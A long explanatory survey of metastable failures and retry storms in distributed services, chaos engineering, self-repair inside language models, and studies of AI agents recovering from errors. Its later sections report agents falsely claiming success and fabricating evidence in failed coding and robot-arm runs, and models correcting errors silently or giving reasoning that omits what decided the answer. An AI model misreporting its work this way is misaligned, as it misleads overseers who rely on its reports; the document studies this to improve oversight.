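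*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports and added one from Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. About 45% of triggers were engineers' errors or undetected bugs, and about 35% of incidents involved a surge in load. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted more than three days. In over half of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, such as by rejecting requests.

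The survey cannot show what share of all outages are metastable, because companies usually publish reports only on serious incidents. Many reports also lacked detail, so the researchers had to use judgment and marked several cases as only plausible. Their figure for Amazon Web Services (AWS) is more informative about severe outages: at least four of its 15 major outages in a decade were metastable.

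### Spare capacity and the safety margin

Huang and colleagues also derived a load below which a service always recovers once the trigger is gone:

highest safe load = normal capacity / (largest increase in load × largest loss of capacity)

The two factors in the denominator describe the feedback loop's worst case. With three retries, load can quadruple. If overload doesn't reduce capacity, a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second is therefore safe only below 250.

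At 600 requests per second, this service has 40% of its capacity to spare, but if every attempt times out, retries turn those 600 requests into 2,400 attempts. The safety margin is therefore much smaller than the spare capacity suggests, and no load is completely safe if retries are unlimited. The margin depends on the retry setting, which a graph of normal load does not show.

A service above the safe load may still recover, depending on the trigger. Huang and colleagues tested this with a MongoDB database on three servers by briefly taking away most of the main server's processing power. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and then retried up to four times.

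| Requests per second | Processing power removed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Did not recover |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, clients made about 20,000 attempts per second, but only about 600 succeeded. The researchers watched for 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery. A difference of two percentage points or one second separated a brief disturbance from a lasting outage, though the exact boundary is uncertain because they report one run for each setting. Surviving a disturbance is therefore weak evidence that a service would survive a slightly larger one.

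Queue length also affects whether a service recovers from a surge. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for a reply and retry up to five times. After a ten-minute surge, the server recovered if its queue could hold 35 requests but not if it could hold 150. Dividing the queue length by the server's rate suggests why. A request at the end of the long queue waits 15 seconds, so the client has given up before the server reaches it. The longest wait in the short queue is 3.5 seconds, which is within the client's five-second limit.

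Operators often accept some risk of metastable failure because avoiding it is expensive. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests per second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000 per second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Keeping the load low enough for the database to handle alone would mean giving up most of the benefit of the cache.

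Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, criticised this approach for describing symptoms. In their view, the underlying fault is that components which are stable on their own can destabilise each other, and poor scheduling turns this fault into a failure. In their model of a retry storm, the server wastes time on retries of requests it has already answered. Either waiting longer before each successive retry or serving original requests before retries solves the problem. They also point out that limiting the number of retries does not eliminate metastable failures. This fits the formula, since a limit raises the highest safe load but cannot raise it to full capacity.

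Engineers who misunderstand the feedback loop can make it stronger. During a 2014 outage of Amazon's SimpleDB database, storage servers stopped working after several failed attempts to reach an overloaded service. Engineers concluded that the servers should have kept trying, and decided to let them retry without limit. About a year later, persistent retries caused a similar outage in another Amazon database, DynamoDB.

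### Chaos engineering

Chaos engineering tests such repair mechanisms by causing faults in a live service. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2016) described how Netflix did this. Its engineers measured normal operation, which they called the steady state, by the number of videos users started per second. This number varied predictably over the day. They predicted that a certain disturbance would not change it, caused the disturbance for some users, and compared them with a control group.

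Netflix's bookmarks service, for example, remembers where a user stopped watching. If it fails, videos should start from the beginning. To test this, Netflix can make all calls to the service fail for 1% of users and check whether they start as many videos as an unaffected 1%.

Netflix also limited the harm that an experiment could do. According to the 2019 paper by Basiri and colleagues, experiments ran only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers were available. All experiments together could affect at most 5% of a region's traffic, and the platform automatically stopped any experiment that harmed users too much.

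The experiments revealed several timeouts that engineers had set wrongly. Netflix found others by listing the settings in one place. In a sample warning from its software, the outer layer of a call times out after one second, although the inner layer may need up to four. Any retry that the inner layer makes after the first second is useless, but nobody would notice as long as the first attempts succeed.

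A chaos experiment measures whether one disturbance changes the steady state for the users in the sample. Like other fault injection, it does not measure a failure rate, and it covers only the kind of fault that the engineers caused. In one Netflix experiment, the system handled errors from a service well. A later incident involved a different kind of fault, in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them.

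The choice of steady state also affects which failures an experiment detects. If the measure is the total number of videos started, a video that starts from the beginning because its bookmark is missing still counts as a success, and a fault that stops all streaming on a rare brand of television hardly changes the total. Netflix engineers also watched internal measures such as response times during experiments, and sometimes stopped an experiment because of them even when users were not affected.

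Limiting the harm to a small share of users can also hide a metastable failure. If 1% of users make four attempts per request instead of one, a service that all users share receives only 3% more attempts, but it would receive four times as many if all users did so. Tests under heavy load are better suited to finding this problem, and the metastable failure at Twitter occurred during such a test.

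### When retries are good practice

Retries are still useful. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, write that retries and similar mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in public clouds. Retries work well when a fault is brief or affects only a few machines, because the next attempt will probably succeed. When most of the service is overloaded, retries mainly add load.

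Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of its book on running large services, describes two limits on retries. A request gets at most three attempts, and a client (a program that uses the service) may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. The second limit, known as a retry budget, holds the increase in requests to about 10% when a service is overloaded, whereas the first limit alone could let requests almost triple. For the service with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second, such a budget would raise the highest safe load from 250 to about 909 requests per second.

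A retry budget also makes a serious decline visible. Suppose the earlier example with three retries also has a budget of 10 retries per 100 requests. If 1% of attempts fail, the budget makes no difference. If 30% fail, only 10 retries are available for the 30 first attempts that failed, and seven of them succeed. Users then see 23% of requests fail instead of 0.8%. If the service had enough capacity for more retries, some of these failures were avoidable, so operators should not rely on the budget to reveal a decline. They can detect it before users do by counting attempts as well as requests.

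Google also uses attempt counts to decide when to stop retrying. Each request includes the number of times the client has already tried it. An overloaded server that has recently received many repeated requests signals the client not to retry, because other servers are probably overloaded too. Only the layer directly above the overloaded one should retry, because if three layers each make up to three attempts, one request can turn into 27.

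Retry budgets protect a service but do not ensure that every request gets an answer. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) spent 107 seconds overloading vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users, then reduced new requests to 60% of its capacity for 12 minutes. With up to three retries and no other control, none of the requests from those 12 minutes succeeded on any of the three models tested. A retry budget restored service, but many requests from the overload never got an answer. With each retry connected to the work already under way for the same request, every request from the overload onwards got an answer, though some were late.

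Counting attempts at the client does not show how much work they cause. On the model that Zhang and Wang traced in detail, vLLM's own counter missed a third to a half of the input text that vLLM had processed. The counter includes an input only when the first word of the answer appears, and abandoned attempts often ended before then.

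## Language models that correct themselves and what they report, 2023 to 2026

A client can count its retries because each one is a separate request. A language model can also compensate for a missing or wrong step while answering a single request, and no counter records it. Some of this compensation happens between the layers of its neural network, and some in the reasoning it writes before answering.

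### Compensation inside the network

A language model passes its input through dozens of layers, each of which adds its output to a running total. The model then converts the total into a score for every possible next word. To find out how much a layer matters, researchers use a form of fault injection. They replace the layer's output, for example with its output for an unrelated text, and measure how far the expected word's score falls.

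In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed one of the middle attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, later layers restored about 70% of the score that the leading word had lost. Another attention layer contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally lower the leading word's score lowered it less.

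Removing a component to measure its contribution gives too low an estimate when later components compensate for the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a component that adds 0.5 to the score of the right word. If removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several families of models on ordinary text. The compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. For some words it exceeded the loss, so the prediction improved without the head.

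Part of this self-repair happens because the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size before calculating its scores. Removing a component usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. In an invented example, the right word has a score of 15, and removing a component that contributes 0.5 makes the rest of the score grow by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect makes up for around 30% of an attention head's contribution on average, but they treat the figure as rough.

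Removal tests can also miss backups altogether. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model. In a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone a drink, the model has to continue with "Mary". Three attention heads produce much of the model's preference for "Mary", which normally leads "John" by 2.57 points. Removing all three changes the lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all 11 does 1.9 times as much damage as the combined effects of removing each one alone.

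In the intact model, an idle backup head can look exactly like a head that has nothing to do with the task. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each head twice, once with the three main heads present and once without them. The heads whose effect grew most when the main heads were absent were probably backups. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

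Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later component was already working against the earlier one, and that removing the earlier one ends this opposition rather than switching on a repair. Suppose one component adds 10 points to a score and a second always subtracts 40% of that, for a net gain of 6. If researchers remove the first component, the second has nothing left to subtract from, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The 4-point difference looks like repair, but no component has taken over the first one's work.

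To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened a signal in four models that were judging statements true or false. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup should start working only once the signal is weak enough. Fifty-two of those 68 were counterweights. So were seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 example, which means the two 2026 papers explain the same circuit differently. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, apparent repair is weaker evidence of spare capacity than it seems. But they selected components with an easily readable effect on words like "true" and "false", so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

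Layers also counteract each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened roughly 8 to 12 times per word or punctuation mark. The number of reversals can't serve as an error count, because a layer may be discarding one of several candidates from the previous layer, which is a normal step in a calculation.

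### Corrections missing from written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer could count the errors and corrections in this text, but would miss any that the model did not write down.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether models mention their corrections. They took correct solutions to school maths problems by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, changed one number that the answer depended on, and had the model continue from there. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 20 pens. The model has written that there are 96 pens, and the researchers change this to 97. If the model continues with "97 − 20 = 76", it has reached the right answer from the wrong number without a word about the error. (This example is invented.)

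The researchers read the continuations by hand and separated announced corrections from unannounced ones. All three models recovered more often when the number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1, but they differed in what they reported. With the larger error, GPT-4 announced more corrections and made fewer without comment, while Claude 3 Opus announced slightly fewer and made many more without comment. Counting only announced corrections would therefore have wrongly suggested that Claude 3 Opus repaired large errors less often than small ones.

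When prompted to watch for mistakes and fix them, all three models announced more corrections, but total recoveries rose only slightly in two of them and did not measurably change in the third. A count of announced corrections can therefore rise after a change of prompt even if the model makes no more errors and repairs hardly any more of them.

A further test used only GPT-4. The model recovered most often when the correct number was available earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice, which made it look more credible. At least in this setting, an error that has already spread is harder to repair.

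It is less clear how often models silently correct their own errors. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) says that such corrections appear frequently in multi-step maths problems, and cites research by Arcuschin and colleagues. But in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found only cases that were probably explained by data contamination, meaning that the models had seen the problems and their answers in training. A model that remembers the answer can write a wrong step and still finish correctly without repairing anything, but it might fail on a new problem.

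Arcuschin and colleagues have stronger evidence that written reasoning can omit what determined the answer. They tested 15 models and a baseline model on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to one question about location 198 times out of 200, based on which hemisphere each place was in. It also answered no to the reverse question 126 times out of 200. The reasoning in its example answer was that places on different continents could not be compared in this way.

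The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These strict criteria probably miss milder cases, but they also count some pairs by chance. When the researchers collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, only 76% of the pairs still qualified. Changing the order of the question may also change which facts a model recalls, which would produce contradictions without any hidden preference for an answer.

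### Is a silent correction unfaithful?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* argues that reasoning with a silent correction is unfaithful. A reader who followed the written steps exactly would get a different answer, so the model must have used a calculation that it did not write down. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test for unfaithful reasoning, defines it to include steps that look coherent but have no causal connection to the answer. A wrong number that the model ignores could be such a step.

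However, one ignored number is weak evidence about the other steps. A person who miscopies a figure but calculates with the right one has made a writing error, and the rest of the working may still be an accurate account. In the experiments by Yee and colleagues, the wrong number did not come from the model, and the right one was sometimes available in the question. Yee and colleagues also object to treating every recovery as unfaithful, because a model may point out the error and explain how it fixed it.

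An overseer who estimates reliability by counting announced corrections will miss the wrong number, whether it was a writing slip or a reasoning error. The distinction matters more for predicting what happens when the model gets worse at repairing its errors, because only a reasoning error could have made the answer wrong.

### When a second look helps

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that when models reviewed their reasoning without outside feedback, their answers did not improve and often got worse. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

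A short calculation shows how review can do harm. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab

Suppose a model reviews its answers, fixing 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 5% of the right ones. If it was right half the time before the review, accuracy rises by 12.5 points. If it was right 90% of the time, accuracy falls by 1.5 points, because there are nine right answers for every wrong one. At 90% accuracy, the review helps only if it spoils fewer than about 3.3% of right answers. A failed test or an error message can help by showing the model which answers need revision.

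Agents in 2026 get such feedback from their tools and surroundings, and they repair many of their errors. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, had models control a simulated robot arm in three versions of each of 40 tasks. Every task contained a trap, such as a key that turns only anticlockwise. The agents had up to three attempts and learned only at the end of each attempt whether they had succeeded. The table shows the two agents with the highest overall success within three attempts.

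| Outcome | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt, without error | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| Success on the first attempt, after repairing an error | 43.3% | 32.5% |
| Success on the second or third attempt | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| Failure on all attempts | 13.3% | 17.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had similar first-attempt success rates, at 50% and 47.5%. But GPT-6 Astra made an error in 93.3% of first attempts and repaired 46% of those, while Opus 5.5 made an error in 85% and repaired 38%. Without repair, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in 8 of 120 first attempts and Opus 5.5 in 18. Versions A and B at the start show the same pattern, though the gap between the two models is uncertain with so few runs. The error rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers designed the tasks to cause errors.

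Trying again explains only part of the later successes. On tasks that restarted from scratch after a failure, Opus 5.5 succeeded on the first attempt 44% of the time. Success within three attempts rose to 58% when a new agent with no memory of earlier attempts made each retry, and to 79% when the same agent continued with its full history. So about 14 points of the 35-point gain came from repetition and the other 21 from keeping the history.

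Telling an agent what went wrong helped even more. Xie and colleagues started with first attempts that had failed because of a hidden physical or geometric property, or a chain of traps. They then gave new agents one try each, with the record of the failed attempt and different amounts of additional information.

| Information given to the new agent | Opus 5.5 success | GPT-6 Astra success |
|---|---|---|
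| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% |
| Also how far the result was from the goal | 53% | 50% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% |
| Also a repair that works | 83% | 86% |

The figures come from only 15 failed attempts for Opus 5.5 and 14 for GPT-6 Astra, each repeated once, so small differences mean little. But the jump for Opus 5.5 when it had the cause is too large to dismiss. It could usually carry out the repair but had not identified the fault. A single coverage figure would combine diagnosis and repair, although a better error message might improve only diagnosis.

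### Noticing a problem and reporting success

The simulator records every object's position, so it also reveals false claims of success, which coding agents make too. In two tasks with hard-to-see obstacles, the agents in LEAF claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had noticed something unusual in 69% of the attempts they falsely called successful, but dismissed it as normal.

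In one of these tasks, the agent has to put two blue cubes into a box with an almost invisible lid. When Opus 5.5 lowered a cube, the arm repeatedly stopped too early. The model concluded that the cube had reached the bottom of the box and released it. It later reported that the cubes were "all resting flat and verified", but both blue ones were lying on the lid. The log contained the information needed to detect the error, but the final report included only the wrong explanation.

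Prompting Opus 5.5 to verify every part of the goal raised its success on such tasks only from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause. The camera image can look right even with a transparent lid in place, so looking again can confirm the mistake. In one run, a new agent that knew about the lid first lowered its empty gripper to feel for it, then pushed the lid off and finished the task.

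Agents also lost track of work they had already finished. In tasks with several steps, a later movement undid an earlier step in 36% of attempts by Opus 5.5 and about half of those by GPT-6 Astra. At most a third of the affected attempts ended with everything restored. The agents had marked the step as done in their plan and seldom checked it again, so the damage usually remained as a latent fault.

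Xie and colleagues then wrote prompt rules telling the agent to run small, reversible tests before doing anything it cannot undo, recheck finished steps, and investigate anomalies instead of explaining them away. With these rules, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of false completion claims fell from 22% to 14%, and its rate of success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%.

Success and accurate reporting do not always improve together. Another add-on, RPent, raised the original agent's success within three attempts to 84%, but false completion claims also rose, to 28%. Someone comparing the two systems by success alone would miss that RPent's reports were less trustworthy.

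### Errors that surface many steps later

An agent that uses office software may get no sign that something has gone wrong, whereas a robot gets some sign when its arm stops early. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to audit subscriptions. It skipped the real billing records and invented charges at step 14. The false figures went into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into the draft of a post, so correcting only the post would leave the memo wrong.

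OS-RecoveryEval is a test built from 619 failed runs by six models. The researchers identified the decisive error in each run, repaired earlier, unrelated slips, and replayed the run up to a chosen point between 0 and 25 steps after the error. The model that had made the error then took over. The test contains 2,250 such starting points.

Without a hint, the models explicitly said something was wrong in only 19.8% to 37.7% of cases. GPT 5.5 had the highest rate, with 26 of 69. It recovered in 21.7% of cases, even though it completed 85% of the same set of tasks when it started normally. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 23.7% of cases, compared with 69% completed from a normal start.

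These rates show that errors which survive a model's repairs are hard for the same model to find on a second try. They understate detection coverage for all errors, because the test uses only errors from runs that had already failed and leaves out those the models repaired in time. The count also misses any silent corrections, because it includes an error only if the model says it noticed it.

Recovery depended heavily on the type of error. When the models took over immediately after the error, they recovered in 48 of the 619 runs. Thirty-three of those 48 errors were execution slips such as wrong clicks, which are visible on the next screen, and none were planning errors. When the models were told that there was an error, they recovered in 63 runs, and most of the additional recoveries involved misread information. When they were also told where the error was, they recovered in 86 runs,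 and most of the further recoveries involved planning errors. A log of repairs would therefore contain mainly execution slips, which made up only 19% of the decisive errors.

Recovery also depended on how far the agent had moved on from the error. The agents could see only their last 20 screenshots, and at 25 steps after the error, when the screenshot of the mistake was no longer available, no model recovered without a hint. When the error was in an application that the agent had since left, the agent went back to it in only 33% of runs. In the others, it just patched the later results. Knowing the error's location raised the share that went back to 93%, but only 9% of all these runs recovered.

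Agents may also be able to repair more errors than they try to. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took successful runs, sent the agent off course partway through, and tested whether it could restore the earlier state. They checked each restoration by comparing the screen with the original and replaying the remaining actions to see whether the task still succeeded. The replay can catch changes that the screen doesn't show, such as a change to a hidden settings file.

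Agents that simply carried on rarely restored the earlier state. Success rose more than tenfold when the researchers used the models explicitly for recovery. But the researchers also gave the models a picture of that state and other information about it, which an agent in real use would have to work out for itself.

Training can make a model better at normal tasks without making it better at correcting its own mistakes. Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on successful runs only. Its success rate on new tasks rose from 9.2% to 13.8%, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%. When they trained the original model on examples of recovery instead, its recovery rate rose to 10.3% and its success rate to 24.5%.

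## Errors inside agent runs that succeed, 2026

Tests that start from failed runs show which errors cause an agent to fail, but they don't measure how many errors it repairs in runs that succeed. An overseer would need that number to tell version A from version B in the opening example. In 2026 several research groups looked for repaired errors in agents' trajectories. One study found recoveries in 71% of successful runs and another concluded that agents rarely recover, but much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted.

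### What a success rate leaves out

Benchmarks usually rate an agent by the share of tasks it completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds four qualities that engineers look for in aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous machinery.

| Quality | Meaning | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Run each task five times and compare results, actions and costs |
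| Robustness | The agent still succeeds when conditions change | Reword instructions, change data formats or make tools fail, then compare success rates |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence matches its results | Ask the agent after each task how confident it is |
| Safety | The agent breaks few rules and does little harm | Have a language model look for violations and rate their severity |

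They split these qualities into twelve scores between 0 and 1. The score for consistent results, for example, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. If the first always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, it scores 1. If the second solves each task in 60% of its runs, it scores 0.04, because nobody can predict which runs will succeed.

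Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Success rates rose over that period, but overall reliability (an average that leaves out safety) improved only slightly. Even the newest models often solved a task in one run and failed it in the next. Most models handled tool faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

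The newer models' confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but good calibration alone doesn't show which answers are wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same project, notes that the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones got worse in some cases.

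None of the twelve scores counts repaired errors. The score for tool faults divides the success rate with faults by the success rate without them, so an agent that needs ten retries can score as high as one that needs only one. If the first agent needed ten retries in every run, comparing its costs between runs would not reveal the difference either, because they would be consistent.

### Repaired errors in successful coding runs

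Counting repaired errors requires reading the trajectories. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in which automatic tests check the final state of the computer. They combined seven models with three harnesses and kept the 89 tasks for which they had runs from all 21 combinations. After they dropped 75 incomplete runs, 1,794 remained, of which 610 had succeeded and 1,184 had failed.

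In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. But only 27% of all runs with an error succeeded, so 71% is not the agents' recovery rate. Of the about 1,617 runs with an error, about 433 succeeded and 1,184 failed. The second number includes every failed run, because the researchers identified a decisive error in each. If every repaired error would otherwise have made the run fail, the success rate without repair would have been 10% instead of 34%.

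The 27% recovery rate is per run, and the rate per error could be much higher. If a run contains ten independent errors and the agent has an 88% chance of repairing each one, it repairs all ten only 28% of the time.

The models were also old by the end of 2026. They included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers collected runs from May 2025 onwards. The 21 combinations passed between 19% and 45% of tasks, while the later Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82% on a newer version of the benchmark. Newer models also recovered more often in LEAF, the test with a simulated robot arm. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the 27% should not be taken as a figure for current agents.

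### How long recovery stays possible

For each failed run, Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error, the step after which the agent no longer recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

| Event | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Recovery no longer possible | About 12 |
| First visible sign, if there was one | About 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

In one run, an agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, where it wrote every page. The computer did not report that the folder wasn't a repository until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

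Agents had a median of one step to correct a decisive error before recovery became impossible, although the median steps for those two points in the table are about five apart. A few long intervals can produce this difference by shifting the medians. For example, if three runs have decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 12, and recovery becomes impossible at steps 12, 8 and 13, the median steps are 7 and 12, which are five apart. The intervals are ten, one and one, so the median interval is one step. In the real data, 39% of failed runs left no step for recovery, while 20% left more than ten.

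"No longer possible" also overstates the evidence. Zhao and colleagues mean that the agent did not recover after that step, but another attempt from the same point might have succeeded.

Error signals such as failed commands appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents acted on at least one signal in time in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent uses a signal than on whether one appears. But timing may explain part of the gap, because in failed runs only reactions before the point of no return counted, and the first sign came a median of about four steps after that point.

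In 58% of failed runs, the decisive error came from ignoring or misreading information the agent already had or could easily have checked, rather than from a lack of skill. One agent received a message that "sudo", a command that runs other commands with administrator rights, was not installed. It concluded instead that it lacked permission to create a folder, and built the folder in the wrong place.

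Many agents kept trying to repair their work after recovery had become impossible. Only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after that point. In 24%, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after that point. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. An overseer who counts repair attempts should also record how long they last, because a long series of repairs may mean the agent has misdiagnosed the fault.

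### Fabricated success

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated success by claiming a result or a finished task and supporting the claim with fake evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where recovery became impossible, which suggests that fabrication is usually a response to failure rather than its cause.

Terminal-Bench's tests caught these fabrications, but many users have no such tests. In about 308 failed runs, the agent fabricated success. If all 610 successful runs also reported success, about a third of these 918 claims were false. Including failed runs in which the agent reported success by mistake would raise that share.

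*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in five models run on several coding benchmarks. On tasks that none of them could solve, the models behaved alike, often inventing evidence, presenting placeholder output as a real result, or stopping early.

A harness can also present a false result even when the model fabricates nothing. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that answers questions. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the agent that coordinated the team. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The dataset's labels attributed 21 of these failures to a different agent, usually the one that browsed the web.

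### Why other studies report less recovery

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs on software, command-line and biology tasks and found that agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. This figure is not directly comparable with the 71% from Zhao and colleagues because the two percentages have different denominators. The table puts both studies in the same terms, using counts calculated from their published figures.

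| | Zhao and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an error | 1,617 of 1,794 | 1,122 of 2,518 |
| Share of those runs that succeeded | 27% | 31% |
| Successful runs | 610 | 1,151 |
| Share of those runs with an error | 71% | 30% |

The two studies report similar recovery rates per run but differ on how many successful runs contain an error. The gap is wider on Terminal-Bench alone, where one study found errors in 71% of successful runs and the other in 23%. The tasks cannot explain this gap, since both studies took many of their Terminal-Bench runs from the dataset that Li and colleagues built.

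Different definitions of an error probably explain most of the difference between the two studies. Zhao and colleagues count any problematic step as an error, even if the agent soon corrects it. Rahman and colleagues count a step only if it changes something, is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and leads away from any path to a solution. A mistyped command that the agent fixes in the next step would probably count in the first study but not in the second.

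The studies also treat failures differently. Rahman and colleagues found no single mistake to blame in 588 failed runs, or 43% of all failures, because things went wrong gradually. They left these runs out of the recovery rate. Counting them as runs with unrepaired errors would lower the rate from 31% to 20%.

The overall recovery rate also depends on the mix of tasks. After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of software tasks but only 19% of command-line tasks. The overall rate is low mainly because the sample contains about three times as many command-line runs with a mistake as software runs with one. An equal mix would give about 45%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since software projects come with tests that expose many errors. They describe their recovery results as "directional" because the samples were small.

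The agent recovered from mistakes about as often whether or not it acknowledged them in its reasoning. On software tasks, it recovered 76% of the time either way. On command-line tasks, it recovered 18% of the time when it acknowledged the mistake and 16% when it did not. This is another reason not to estimate repairs by counting the mistakes a model acknowledges.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that agents rarely recover from errors. The study tested nine models on artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of payments, applying edits to a string, or using a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. Seven of the nine followed a chain of two links every time, but none followed a chain of 16 in more than a third of attempts.

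Models are unlikely to recover from many errors in such tasks, because a wrong balance triggers no error message and every later balance builds on it. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also small and old.

Mittal found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concluded that agents make new errors more often as a run goes on. But if a step counts as wrong whenever it builds on an earlier wrong value, accuracy would fall even when new errors occur at a constant rate. Mittal's forecast for real benchmarks is also unreliable. It gives a 42% chance of success over eight steps at an average reliability of 61% per step, whereas the study's own formula gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

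Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found no response that fully removed the error. In 72% of the runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Typically, an agent noticed that it was repeating itself and changed its next action but kept the false belief that caused the repetition.

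The researchers selected these runs because they had failed, so they can't be used to estimate a recovery rate. But some of them contain errors that the agents repaired. In 11 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues traced the failure to a later step than the one human annotators had blamed. In most of these 11, the earlier step was a real error, but the agents later repaired it and a different error caused the failure. A recovery rate calculated per run misses such repairs.

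### A model with three states

One error makes the next more likely. In the command-line runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, a step was wrong 5% of the time after a correct step and 58% of the time after a wrong one. Wang and colleagues describe a simple model that accounts for this dependence. At any step, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

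The mean time to failure follows in the same way as for a pair of computers with repair. Call it C from a clean state and X from a contaminated one. A clean run lasts 1/q steps on average before an error, so

C = 1/q + X

A contaminated run stays contaminated for 1/(r + b) steps on average and then becomes clean with probability r/(r + b), so

X = 1/(r + b) + [r/(r + b)]C

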